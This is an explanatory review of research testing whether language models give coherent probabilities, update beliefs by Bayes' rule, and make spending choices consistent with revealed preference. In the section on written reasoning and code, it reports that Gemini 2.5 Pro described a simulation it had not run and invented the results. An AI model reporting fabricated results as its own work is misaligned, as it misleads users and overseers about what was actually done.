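Checking answers against a list of rules can miss contradictions that appear only when many answers are taken together. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes searching every possible combination of bets for a sure profit instead. If the search finds none, the answers are coherent by de Finetti's theorem, and no other test of them can find a contradiction.

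Andrews and Sarkar carried out this search on forecasts of share prices. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. The prompt gave the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and withheld the company's name. The next day's return, on the same scale, falls into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or above 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one, and the model gave a probability for each event in a separate session.

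Let p<sub>i</sub> be the stated probability of event i, and b<sub>i</sub> the number of tickets on it that the bettor buys, or sells if the number is negative. Let M<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The bettor's profit in outcome j is then

Σ<sub>i</sub> b<sub>i</sub>(M<sub>ij</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>).

The bettor chooses the stakes that make the smallest of these profits as large as possible. Since doubling every stake would double the profit, the absolute values of the stakes must add up to at most 1. This is a linear program, meaning that both the goal and the limits are linear, and a computer can solve it exactly.

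In one especially incoherent case, GPT-OSS-120B gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The probabilities of the two parts add up to 0.7833, less than the probability of the whole. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the whole for 0.2722. If the return lands in either part, the bettor collects a third and pays out a third. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the 0.0111 difference.

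That profit also equals the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any single answer. Raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by the same amount is the smallest adjustment that makes the three numbers agree.

The two quantities are always equal. Suppose some coherent forecast q differs from the stated probabilities by at most d on every event. If q were the true distribution, each ticket would be mispriced by at most d, so a bettor with a total stake of 1 could expect to win at most d. A guaranteed profit cannot exceed the expected profit, so the guaranteed profit is also at most d.

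A minimax argument shows that the bettor can always reach this limit. Suppose an opponent picks the probability distribution over outcomes to keep the bettor's expected profit as low as possible. If the opponent picks first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between the opponent's probability and the model's. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, which is the coherent forecast nearest the model's. By the minimax theorem, the bettor can do just as well by moving first, without knowing which distribution the opponent will choose.

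Because this measure counts in percentage points, it gives the same profit, 0.05 per unit staked, for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 as for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01. The market in Paleka and colleagues' study distinguishes between these pairs.

### Fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the answers came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They chose it partly because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials. It was released before the first test date, so its training data could not have included the results.

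A bettor would have made the least from GPT-OSS-120B, an average profit of 0.002 per unit staked, or a fifth of a cent per dollar. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding cannot explain these profits, because the models gave four decimal places, so rounding could create a profit of at most 0.00005. The average profit was highest against Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199, so making its answers coherent on a typical stock-day would have meant changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

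Nobody could collect these sums, since no one trades at the models' prices. The profit also depends on which events the researchers ask about, because adding an event can raise the profit but never lower it.

The models' accuracy varied much less than their profits. Brier scores ran from 0.197 to 0.216, while profits differed by a factor of about 100. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had profits that differed by more than sampling error, but only 32 had Brier scores that did. Part of this contrast is probably due to the subject of the questions, since next-day returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who ignored the price history and always gave the curve's probabilities for the 14 events would have an expected Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. The models' accuracy might differ more on questions that reward knowledge.

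Even so, more coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the other models were trained on data from after the test dates, and a model that had memorized the returns would score well on both coherence and accuracy. The narrow range of Brier scores suggests that none had memorized much.

The correlation holds for these models but need not hold in general. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) describes a forecaster judging a claim that is true half the time. The forecaster always gives the claim the correct probability, 0 or 1, and always gives its opposite 0.5. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet each pair adds up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. Answers can also be coherent but unrelated to what happens.

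Each model in Potash's test was also more accurate when its answers were more coherent. When a model's direct answer was far from the one its other answers implied, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the two nearly agreed. Which of the two answers was more accurate varied by model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of the cases with a large gap, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer had the smaller average error.

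### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

The rest of Andrews and Sarkar's experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, so other models may react differently. One set asked about combinations, such as stock A landing in one range while stock B lands in another. Adding 16 of these combinations to the separate questions about the two stocks raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the main experiment.

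Adding events can only raise the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Each set had four questions about one stock's return and four about joint events. In the linked sets, the four joint events covered every way one of the single events could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the dispersed sets, each joint event belonged to a different single event, so this constraint did not apply. The linked sets yielded 0.001 more profit on average. In a similar comparison with two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.002. The model therefore often failed to make the joint probabilities add up when asked the questions separately.

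Relevant information did not always raise the bettor's profit, which went down when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen into each range. The profit went up sharply when the prompt instead told the model to count those frequencies itself, use them as a starting point and then apply its judgment. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot.

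Andrews and Sarkar also inserted remarks that should have made no difference, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Most of the seven remarks raised the bettor's profit, including one about a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases, about tenfold, came when the requester expressed optimism or said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

The same remark accompanied all 14 questions, including questions about opposite events, and a gut feeling of 70% cannot be right for both an event and its opposite, though a requester's optimism might carry some information about the stock. Even a small shift towards 70% can make a model's answers inconsistent. Suppose a model would have answered 0.3 for an event and 0.7 for its opposite, and moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The answers become 0.34 and 0.70, which add up to 1.04, so the bettor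 is sure to win 0.02, ten times the average in the main experiment.

The method also works when nobody can check the forecasts for years. Andrews and Sarkar asked about the return on a single trading day two, five and ten years ahead, assuming the company was still listed. The average profits were 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008, about four times the average for the next day.

### Repeated questions and shared prompts

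Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers to each question before looking for a Dutch book. This lowered the profit only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, so random variation between runs is not the main cause of the incoherence. Wording may still matter. Asking whether a return will fall in a range and asking whether it will not are different prompts, and the model can answer each one the same way every time but give two probabilities that don't add up to 100%.

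In the second, each prompt contained several questions. When a prompt included all 14 events, the bettor's profit fell almost to zero, about what rounding would produce. Pairing each event with its opposite also lowered the profit, but pairing events that merely overlapped or excluded each other raised it.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports a similar result for forecasting questions on subjects such as politics and film ratings. Filbry, Melo and Gal tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 2.5 on 30 scenarios, with rules on negation, rewording and nested events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they could make a Dutch book in more than half the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When they asked the questions within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to a single scenario for Gemma. They counted every deviation, however small, so these shares do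 not show how much a bettor would win.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tested models on live prediction markets, also reports that most models correctly handled outcomes that exclude or contain one another.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no shared record to keep separate conversations consistent. The experiment with 14 events fits this explanation, because a model that has assigned probabilities to the four ranges can find the other ten by addition. When someone asks about a single event, the model answers without checking that probability against the others.

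## Do models revise their beliefs consistently when evidence arrives?

The tests so far compared probabilities that a model gave at one time. Bayesian theory also restricts how probabilities may change. Under its rule of conditionalization, an agent who has just learned E should give a claim H the probability it previously gave to H on the assumption that E is true. Bayes' theorem shows how to calculate that number:

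P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The term P(E given H) is the likelihood, meaning how probable the evidence would be if H were true.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tests how models revise their beliefs using invented proteins. In one example, a sample is equally likely to be any of four proteins, and the prompt gives the mean and variance of a measurement for each. The measured value is −1.4657. The likelihood for each protein is the height, at that value, of the bell curve with that protein's mean and variance.

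| Protein | Probability before | Likelihood | Correct probability after | Gemma 4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 0.25 | 0.354 | 0.967 | 0.643 |
| Nebulase | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.357 |
| Thalassogen | 0.25 | almost 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cryovitin | 0.25 | almost 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

For Xylocorein, Bayes' rule gives (0.25 × 0.354) / (0.25 × 0.354 + 0.25 × 0.012) = 0.967. The measurement is about 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, so it should turn even odds into odds of 29 to 1. Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model answering here without written reasoning, picked the right protein but gave it odds of only 1.8 to 1.

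Breaking conditionalization can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to a cloudy morning and 0.8 to rain if the morning is cloudy, but will assign rain only 0.6 once it sees the clouds. The evening before, a bettor sells the agent two tickets. The first costs 0.80 and pays 1 if it rains, with a refund if the morning is clear. The second costs 0.10 and pays 0.20 if the morning is cloudy. On a cloudy morning, the bettor buys back the rain ticket for 0.60, so the agent loses 0.20 on that ticket and gains 0.10 on the other, for a net loss of 0.10. On a clear morning, the agent gets the refund but loses the 0.10 it paid for the second ticket. The scheme works only if the bettor knows in advance how the agent will react to clouds, so this argument is weaker than the one for coherence at a single time.

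### Models trained on an invented language

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, studied whether a network trained only to predict text could learn to follow such rules. Although their models were incoherent at first, they present them as evidence that suitably trained language models can be rational.

They trained small models from scratch on a language about the order of 200 objects. Its only sentences are "a R b", meaning a comes before b, and "a S b", meaning a comes after b. They made 60 collections of 100,000 texts, each written by 15 simulated authors. Every author had a consistent ordering, but the authors were guaranteed to agree on only 5% to 75% of the objects, depending on the collection.

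The models, which the researchers called Rankers, used the design of T5, a Google model that fills gaps in text. To measure a Ranker's belief in "a R b", the researchers hid the R and read the model's internal probability for it, rather than asking the model to state one. For a conditional belief, they put other sentences in front. They then checked a series of requirements on random samples of 1,024 cases, mostly by averaging the squared difference between two numbers that should be equal.

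| Requirement | After training on the authors' texts | After training on its own texts |
|---|---|---|
| "a R b" and "a S b" total 1 | Met | Met |
| The order of the sentences in front makes no difference | Often broken | Much improved |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | Often broken | Much improved |
| "a before c" is at least as probable as "a before b" times "b before c" | Broken in over 15% of cases by some models | Broken less often |
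| A sentence has probability 1 given itself | Broken | Broken |
| A conclusion has probability 1 given its premises | Often broken | No better on average |

Some of these results mean less than they seem to. The first requirement is nearly automatic, because the model divides a single total between R and S when it predicts the hidden letter. Chat models often fail this test, but they receive a claim and its negation as separate questions. The product requirement in the fourth row goes beyond the axioms of probability, as Betz and Richardson acknowledge. If the two premises each have a probability of 0.6, the axioms require the conclusion to have a probability of at least 0.2, not 0.36.

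They also offer explanations for the two remaining failures. The training texts almost never repeat a sentence, so the models had almost no examples to teach them that a sentence supports itself. The failures with premises and conclusions came mostly from conclusions that a model had almost ruled out beforehand, and the rule does not apply to claims with a probability of zero. This second explanation is weaker, because a network of this kind gives very small probabilities but not zero. Still, the premises nearly always raised the probability of the conclusion.

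The improvements came from a second phase of 300 training steps. At each step, the model continued 200 prompts made from its own strongest beliefs. A program took the texts that the model had scored highest, kept the well-formed sentences and hid their middle letters. It then added four sentences by the first-phase authors for every ten of the model's own and trained the model on the mixture. The model therefore learned from consequences it had drawn from its strongest beliefs. Betz and Richardson ran this phase four times for each of the 60 models. They trace the original inconsistency to the way the first phase merges many authors' judgments sentence by sentence.

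In the third phase, the researchers introduced a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. If the authors had ordered six objects from a to f, the new sentence might be that d comes before c, which conflicts with nothing else in the ordering, or that f comes before c, which conflicts with much of it. Training continued as before, except that a fifth of the prompts now included the new sentence.

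The models came to accept the new sentence fully, and their scores on the probability rules did not get significantly worse. Conditionalization requires their other beliefs to move to the conditional probabilities they gave before the evidence arrived. The beliefs moved towards those values but did not reach them. The models also changed their conditional probabilities, which conditionalization keeps fixed. Betz and Richardson conclude that the models are at most "noisy Bayesian agents". The same model could react very differently to similar pieces of evidence.

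To find out what made the difference, they turned off the text generation. When they trained a model on a record of its earlier beliefs and the new sentence, its probabilities collapsed towards 0.5, and its failures on the product requirement more than quadrupled. When they trained it on the new sentence alone, it accepted the sentence but its beliefs became badly incoherent. Adding the sentence to freshly generated texts instead of the prompts worked about as well as the original method. The models therefore needed to keep generating new texts to fit the evidence into their other beliefs.

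Betz and Richardson set out to confirm the hypothesis that some suitably trained language model can be rational. One success is enough to confirm it and no number of failures could refute it, so the study shows what is possible but not how commercial models behave. The invented language also has no ambiguous words and only one way to rephrase a sentence. Betz and Richardson warn that the ambiguity and more varied paraphrases of natural languages might prevent the same result.

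The evidence also arrives differently. The Rankers learned it through hundreds of steps of further training, which changed the network itself. When someone tells a chat model a new fact, the network stays the same, and the model has to take the fact into account from the prompt.

### Evidence in the prompt

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this in models of up to 15 billion parameters that had not been trained as chat assistants. In one example, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to "Jane Austen" and "Charles Dickens" after the words "My favourite author is", first without evidence and then after a stated preference for "subtle irony". The observed update was the change in the log odds between the two names. To calculate the expected update under Bayes' theorem, they reversed the order and compared the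 probability of "subtle irony" after a sentence naming Austen with its probability after one naming Dickens.

Under Bayes' theorem the two updates are equal. In the protein example, the expected update is the logarithm of 29, or 3.4, and the observed update is the logarithm of 1.8, or 0.6. Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons and calculated the correlation between expected and observed updates. They also fitted a line, which would have a slope of 1 if the updates were equal. The table compares a small and a large model from each family.

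| Family | Parameters, billions | Correlation | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
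| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

Larger models had higher correlations, but every model updated too little. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should raise a probability from 50% to 97% raises it only to about 83%. Imran and colleagues do not know why, though the slope was lowest when the evidence was an improbable string of words. Part of the shortfall may be a statistical artifact, because noise in the expected updates would lower the slope even if the model updated correctly on average.

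The finding about model size depends on the measure. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers used the average squared difference between the two updates and found instead that larger models depart further from Bayes' theorem. They dropped that measure because a model that gave every word the same probability would get a perfect score. The correlation ignores the overall scale of the updates, so a model that always moved exactly a tenth of the right distance would also get a perfect score. Larger models seem better at judging which evidence matters more, but their updates can still be far too large or too small. Imran and colleagues suspect that an error-based measure also explains why Fluri and colleagues found so little improvement on Bayes' rule between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

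Chat models can state their confidence, which allows a more direct test. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions with several kinds of evidence. One question asks which part of an animal cell turns food into energy. The true evidence says mitochondria, the conflicting evidence says chloroplasts, and the irrelevant evidence is about something else, such as a flat tire. The coincidental evidence reaches the right answer by a guess or a vague memory. These are the results for science questions:

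| Evidence | GPT-3.5-turbo, confidence | GPT-3.5-turbo, accuracy | GPT-4o, confidence | GPT-4o, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| True | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| True, with some conflicting sentences | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Coincidental | 83.5% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Conflicting | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

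True evidence raised confidence, as it should. Kim and colleagues' method cannot establish their other conclusion, that the models do not reliably lower their confidence when evidence conflicts with their beliefs, because the stated confidence refers to whichever answer the model gives. If a model switches from mitochondria to chloroplasts, we learn little from its confidence in chloroplasts about how far its confidence in mitochondria has fallen. On math problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. That is a serious problem for a user, but a Bayesian who trusted the evidence would also become more confident in a wrong answer.

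The irrelevant evidence is a fairer test, since a passage about a tire should not change an answer about cells. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell by 14 points. GPT-4o's fell by three, which could be chance, because it answered only 200 questions. Passages from a different field distracted the models less than passages on another topic in the same field.

Other experiments found that chat models revised their beliefs too much rather than too little. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system that searches for scientific hypotheses, combining a model's strong prior belief with new evidence by Bayes' rule gave an updated belief of 0.74. When the model combined them itself, it answered 0.51, as if it had no prior belief. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) reports that models also give past evidence less weight than Bayes' rule requires, which can be useful when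 the world has changed since that evidence came in.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, attribute more of the error to the models' initial beliefs. The models they tested often began with wrong expectations about a biased coin but then updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The flips in the prompt also affected the models' predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

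How researchers elicit a model's beliefs may explain some of the disagreement about whether models update too little or too much. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the correlation measure to games in which players have incomplete information. In the early rounds, the models' internal probabilities followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the probabilities they stated, and the updates got worse as the games went on.

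A model's probabilities can also change without new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly and found that their probabilities drifted over the first few answers. A Bayesian's probability should not drift in a predictable direction, because an agent that expects to be more confident later already has a reason to be more confident now.

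### When exact updating gives worse results

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Each model gave its prior probabilities for four hypotheses and the likelihood of the evidence under each. Under Bayes' rule, these numbers determine what the model's updated probabilities should be. Some methods produced nearly those probabilities, while with others the models seemed to follow a rule of thumb learned in training. These rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact updating.

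Chen, Jörke and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose, for example, that two news reports both support a claim, and a model judges each report to be four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the model starts from even odds and treats the reports as independent, it should arrive at odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second report copies the first, the right answer is 4 to 1, or 80%. A model that reacts to the second report less than its own probabilities imply will then be closer to the truth.

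Software that collects a model's probabilities and applies Bayes' rule to them can therefore make the results worse, because it treats every likelihood as correct. This doesn't make incoherence desirable, since a model that accounted for the copying could update exactly and still get the right answer.

### Written reasoning and code

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry and colleagues first checked whether a model's answers formed a probability distribution that could be updated at all. The Dutch books they found across separate chats include these, from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers:

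| First question | Second question | Sure profit for a bettor |
|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election: 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat wins: 55% | 0.05 |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026: 60% | It controls at least 75%: 80% | 0.20 |
| At least 1,000 people die in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% | 0.07 |

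The second row breaks the rule that a claim cannot be more probable than one it entails. At least one pair in the study is an imperfect test of consistency. Qwen 2.5 gave a 70% chance that courts would "block" certain restrictions on postal voting and a 60% chance that they would "strike down" the restrictions. The study counts this as an inconsistency, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

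Most of the contradictions disappeared within a single chat, so Filbry and colleagues tested updating within single chats. In the protein task, a model chose up to six experiments, one at a time, and revised its probabilities for eight proteins after each result. They also had models play 20 Questions, in which the player has to guess an animal. That game has no outside source for the correct probabilities, so they calculated them from the model's own judgments of how well each animal would fit each answer.

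Without written reasoning, all five models in the study updated badly. By the end, the probability they gave to the right answer was on average more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian player. With reasoning switched on, the three newer models came close to the exact answer in the protein task. In the example at the start, Gemma 4 now gave exactly 0.967 and 0.033. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips, and the models often used thousands of extra tokens to recheck correct answers.

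A harder version of the protein task has no exact formula and requires a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified this but could not run code, so it described a simulation it had not run and invented the results. It gave 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it gave a probability of zero to two proteins whose correct probabilities were 0.162 and 0.261. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a working simulation, and its four probabilities were all within 0.015 of the correct ones.

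The protein task gives the model every number it needs, so a good result shows that the model can apply Bayes' rule but doesn't show whether it revises its own opinions consistently. Potash's test showed a similar contrast between items that supplied every number and items that called for judgment. The animal game is closer to ordinary use because the likelihoods come from the model itself. Reasoning improved all three models there too, but even the best, Gemma 4, stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions.

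## Do models' spending choices fit a single set of preferences?

The standard account of rationality requires consistent choices as well as coherent probabilities. Nobody can observe a utility function directly, so economists infer preferences from purchases. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals that they like the first at least as much as the second. If the second bundle cost less, they must like the first strictly more, assuming that more is always better. This approach, called revealed preference, lets a researcher test whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser wants.

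### Contradictory purchases

Suppose an agent with 10 to spend buys 2 apples and 4 pears when apples cost 1 each and pears cost 2. Prices then change to 2 for apples and 1 for pears, and the agent buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

| Prices | Cost of 2 apples, 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples, 2 pears |
|---|---|---|
| Apples 1, pears 2 | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Apples 2, pears 1 | 8 | 10 (bought) |

The agent bought a different bundle each time, spending 10 when the other cost only 8. It therefore strictly prefers each bundle to the other, which no ranking allows.

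The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of purchases. When an agent buys bundle x<sub>i</sub> at prices p<sub>i</sub>, it spends p<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>i</sub>, and bundle x<sub>j</sub> would have cost p<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>j</sub>. Bundle x<sub>i</sub> is directly revealed preferred to x<sub>j</sub> if p<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>j</sub> ≤ p<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>i</sub>. Under GARP, if a chain of such preferences leads from x<sub>i</sub> to x<sub>j</sub>, then x<sub>i</sub> must have cost at least as much as x<sub>j</sub> when the agent bought x<sub>j</sub>.

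The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. As Andrews stresses, testing for GARP therefore detects every set of purchases that no such function can explain, just as the Dutch book test, by de Finetti's theorem, detects every incoherent set of probabilities.

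To find such a function, one looks for a utility u<sub>i</sub> and a positive number λ<sub>i</sub>, the value of an extra unit of money, for each purchase, so that for every pair

u<sub>j</sub> − u<sub>i</sub> ≤ λ<sub>i</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>j</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>i</sub>).

In the example, the first purchase requires u<sub>2</sub> to be at least 2λ<sub>1</sub> below u<sub>1</sub>, and the second requires u<sub>1</sub> to be at least 2λ<sub>2</sub> below u<sub>2</sub>, so no solution exists. When a solution exists, one can define the utility of any bundle x as the smallest u<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>·x − p<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>i</sub>) across all the purchases. Any bundle the agent could afford at purchase i then has a utility of at most u<sub>i</sub>, the utility of the bundle it bought.

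*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that detailed records of one person's choices almost always contain some violations, so a pass-or-fail test is of limited use. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the violations are. At efficiency level e, a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than e times what the agent spent. The CCEI is the largest e, up to 1, at which the choices satisfy GARP.

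In the example, the rejected bundle cost 8 out of a budget of 10 both times. At any level above 0.8, it still costs less than the reduced budget, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8, the reduced budget is exactly 8, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) compares a score of 0.95 to a consumer wasting 5% of their budget. By that comparison, this agent wastes 20%.

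Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Such ties are very unlikely when prices are drawn at random. Another measure, the money pump index, is positive whenever GARP fails. In the example, a trader could buy each bundle for 8 at the prices where the agent rejected it and sell it to the agent for 10 at the other prices. The trader would make 4 on sales of 20, which gives an index of 0.2.

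### GPT-3.5-turbo with 100 points to spend

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied this test to GPT-3.5-turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision maker and gave it 100 points to divide between two goods, in 25 rounds with different prices. The goods came from four domains:

- Risk: two assets, each with a 50% chance of being the one that pays out.
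- Time: money today and money in a month.
- Social: money for the decision maker and money for a stranger.
- Food: meat and tomatoes.

They ran each set of 25 rounds 100 times at temperature 0, for a total of 10,000 decisions. They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample.

The baseline prompt stated what one point would buy, for example that each point invested in Asset A returned $0.80. A second format inverted the price and said that every 1.25 points returned $1. A third replaced the free division of points with a list of 11 options from the same budget line. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of the three formats. These are the average CCEI scores:

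| Domain | People, baseline | GPT, baseline | GPT, inverted prices | GPT, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the baseline format, GPT scored higher than people in every domain, and between 81 and 95 of its 100 runs contained no violations. The task was hard enough to detect inconsistent choices, since 99.9% of simulated agents choosing at random violated GARP. Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 made no significant difference to the scores, although GPT then failed to give a valid answer 4.7% and 9.8% of the time, respectively. Telling it to act as, for example, an elderly or female decision maker made no difference either.

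The other two formats lowered GPT's scores in all four domains. With inverted prices, 88% of the runs in the social domain scored below 0.9. People's scores also fell, but by less. Inverting the prices did not change what GPT could afford, but its choices no longer followed the prices, even though it had answered test questions about the format correctly. In one, it worked out that 90 points would return $72 at 1.25 points per dollar.

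Chen and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the goods' relative price and the relative quantities GPT bought. A correlation of −1 means that GPT always bought relatively less of a good when its relative price was higher. In the baseline format, GPT's average correlations were between −0.95 and −0.99, compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for people. With inverted prices, GPT's averages ranged from −0.50 for food to +0.27 in the social domain, where it tended to buy relatively more of a good when its relative price was higher.

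### When a simple rule passes the test

An agent that ignores prices and always puts 50 points on each good gets a perfect CCEI. Its choices match those of someone maximizing log x + log y, where x and y are the quantities of the two goods, because that person always spends half the budget on each. Chen and colleagues used the price correlation to check that GPT's choices were not clustered in one area, but an even split would also pass that check. Fifty points buy fewer units of a good when its price rises, so the correlation would be exactly −1.

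Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to GPT's choices, which show that it was not splitting its points evenly in the baseline format. In each function, the parameter α is the weight on one of the goods (the better outcome, money today, money for oneself, or meat), and ρ measures how readily the chooser switches to the cheaper good.

| Domain | α, people | α, GPT | ρ, people | ρ, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
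| Risk | 0.618 | 0.508 | 0.335 | 0.488 |
| Time | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.981 | 0.466 |
| Social | 0.735 | 0.512 | 0.330 | 0.520 |
| Food | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.386 | 0.491 |

Chen and colleagues interpret these numbers as preferences, concluding that GPT is more patient than people, more generous to strangers and less fond of meat. But GPT's parameters are close to 0.5 in every domain, while people's vary widely, and a single rule of thumb would produce this pattern.

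If α is 0.5, and a point buys M units of the first good or N units of the second, the function implies that the chooser divides the points in the ratio

(M/N)<sup>ρ/(1−ρ)</sup>.

At ρ = 0, the rule splits the points evenly. At ρ = 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the points are proportional to the returns. With returns of $0.80 and $0.20 per point, the rule gives 80 points to the first good and 20 to the second. In the test questions, GPT split its points 80 to 20 between itself and a stranger, and 75 to 25 between today and next month. It may have applied similar arithmetic to meat and tomatoes as to risky assets. That would still count as rational under Afriat's theorem, which concerns only the choices themselves.

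Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT used common phrases from its training data when the format was unfamiliar. Inverted prices might have prompted a "50-50 split", and a list of options might have led it to choose the first or the last. This cannot be the whole explanation, because an agent that always split its points evenly or always took the first option would have scored 1. The low scores mean that GPT switched between rules or applied them erratically.

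Even a high score in each format would not have shown that a model's choices fit a single set of preferences. Suppose an agent always divides its 100 points in proportion to the numbers in the prompt. If the returns are $0.80 and $0.20 per point, it gets $64 from the first good and $4 from the second. The inverted prompt gives the same prices as 1.25 and 5 points per dollar, so the agent puts 20 points on the first good and 80 on the second, and gets $16 from each. It would score 1 within either format, and in the inverted format it would look like someone who always wants equal amounts of both goods. But over enough budgets, its choices in the two formats would contradict each other, because no single utility function produces both patterns.

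Separate scores for each format therefore cannot show whether a model has one set of preferences. Pooling the formats before calculating the CCEI could lower the score but not raise it, because every contradiction within a format would remain and new ones might appear between formats.

### Budget tests on newer models

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with four newer models. Two of the researchers, Tracy Xiao Liu and Songfa Zhong, had also worked on the original study. Each model again made 25 decisions per run, with 100 runs per condition. In the baseline, the model answered one question at a time and could see the conversation so far. The researchers also tried a list of 21 options, and a single prompt containing all 25 tasks.

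| Model | Domain | Baseline | 21 options | All tasks in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4o | Social | 0.994 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Social | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
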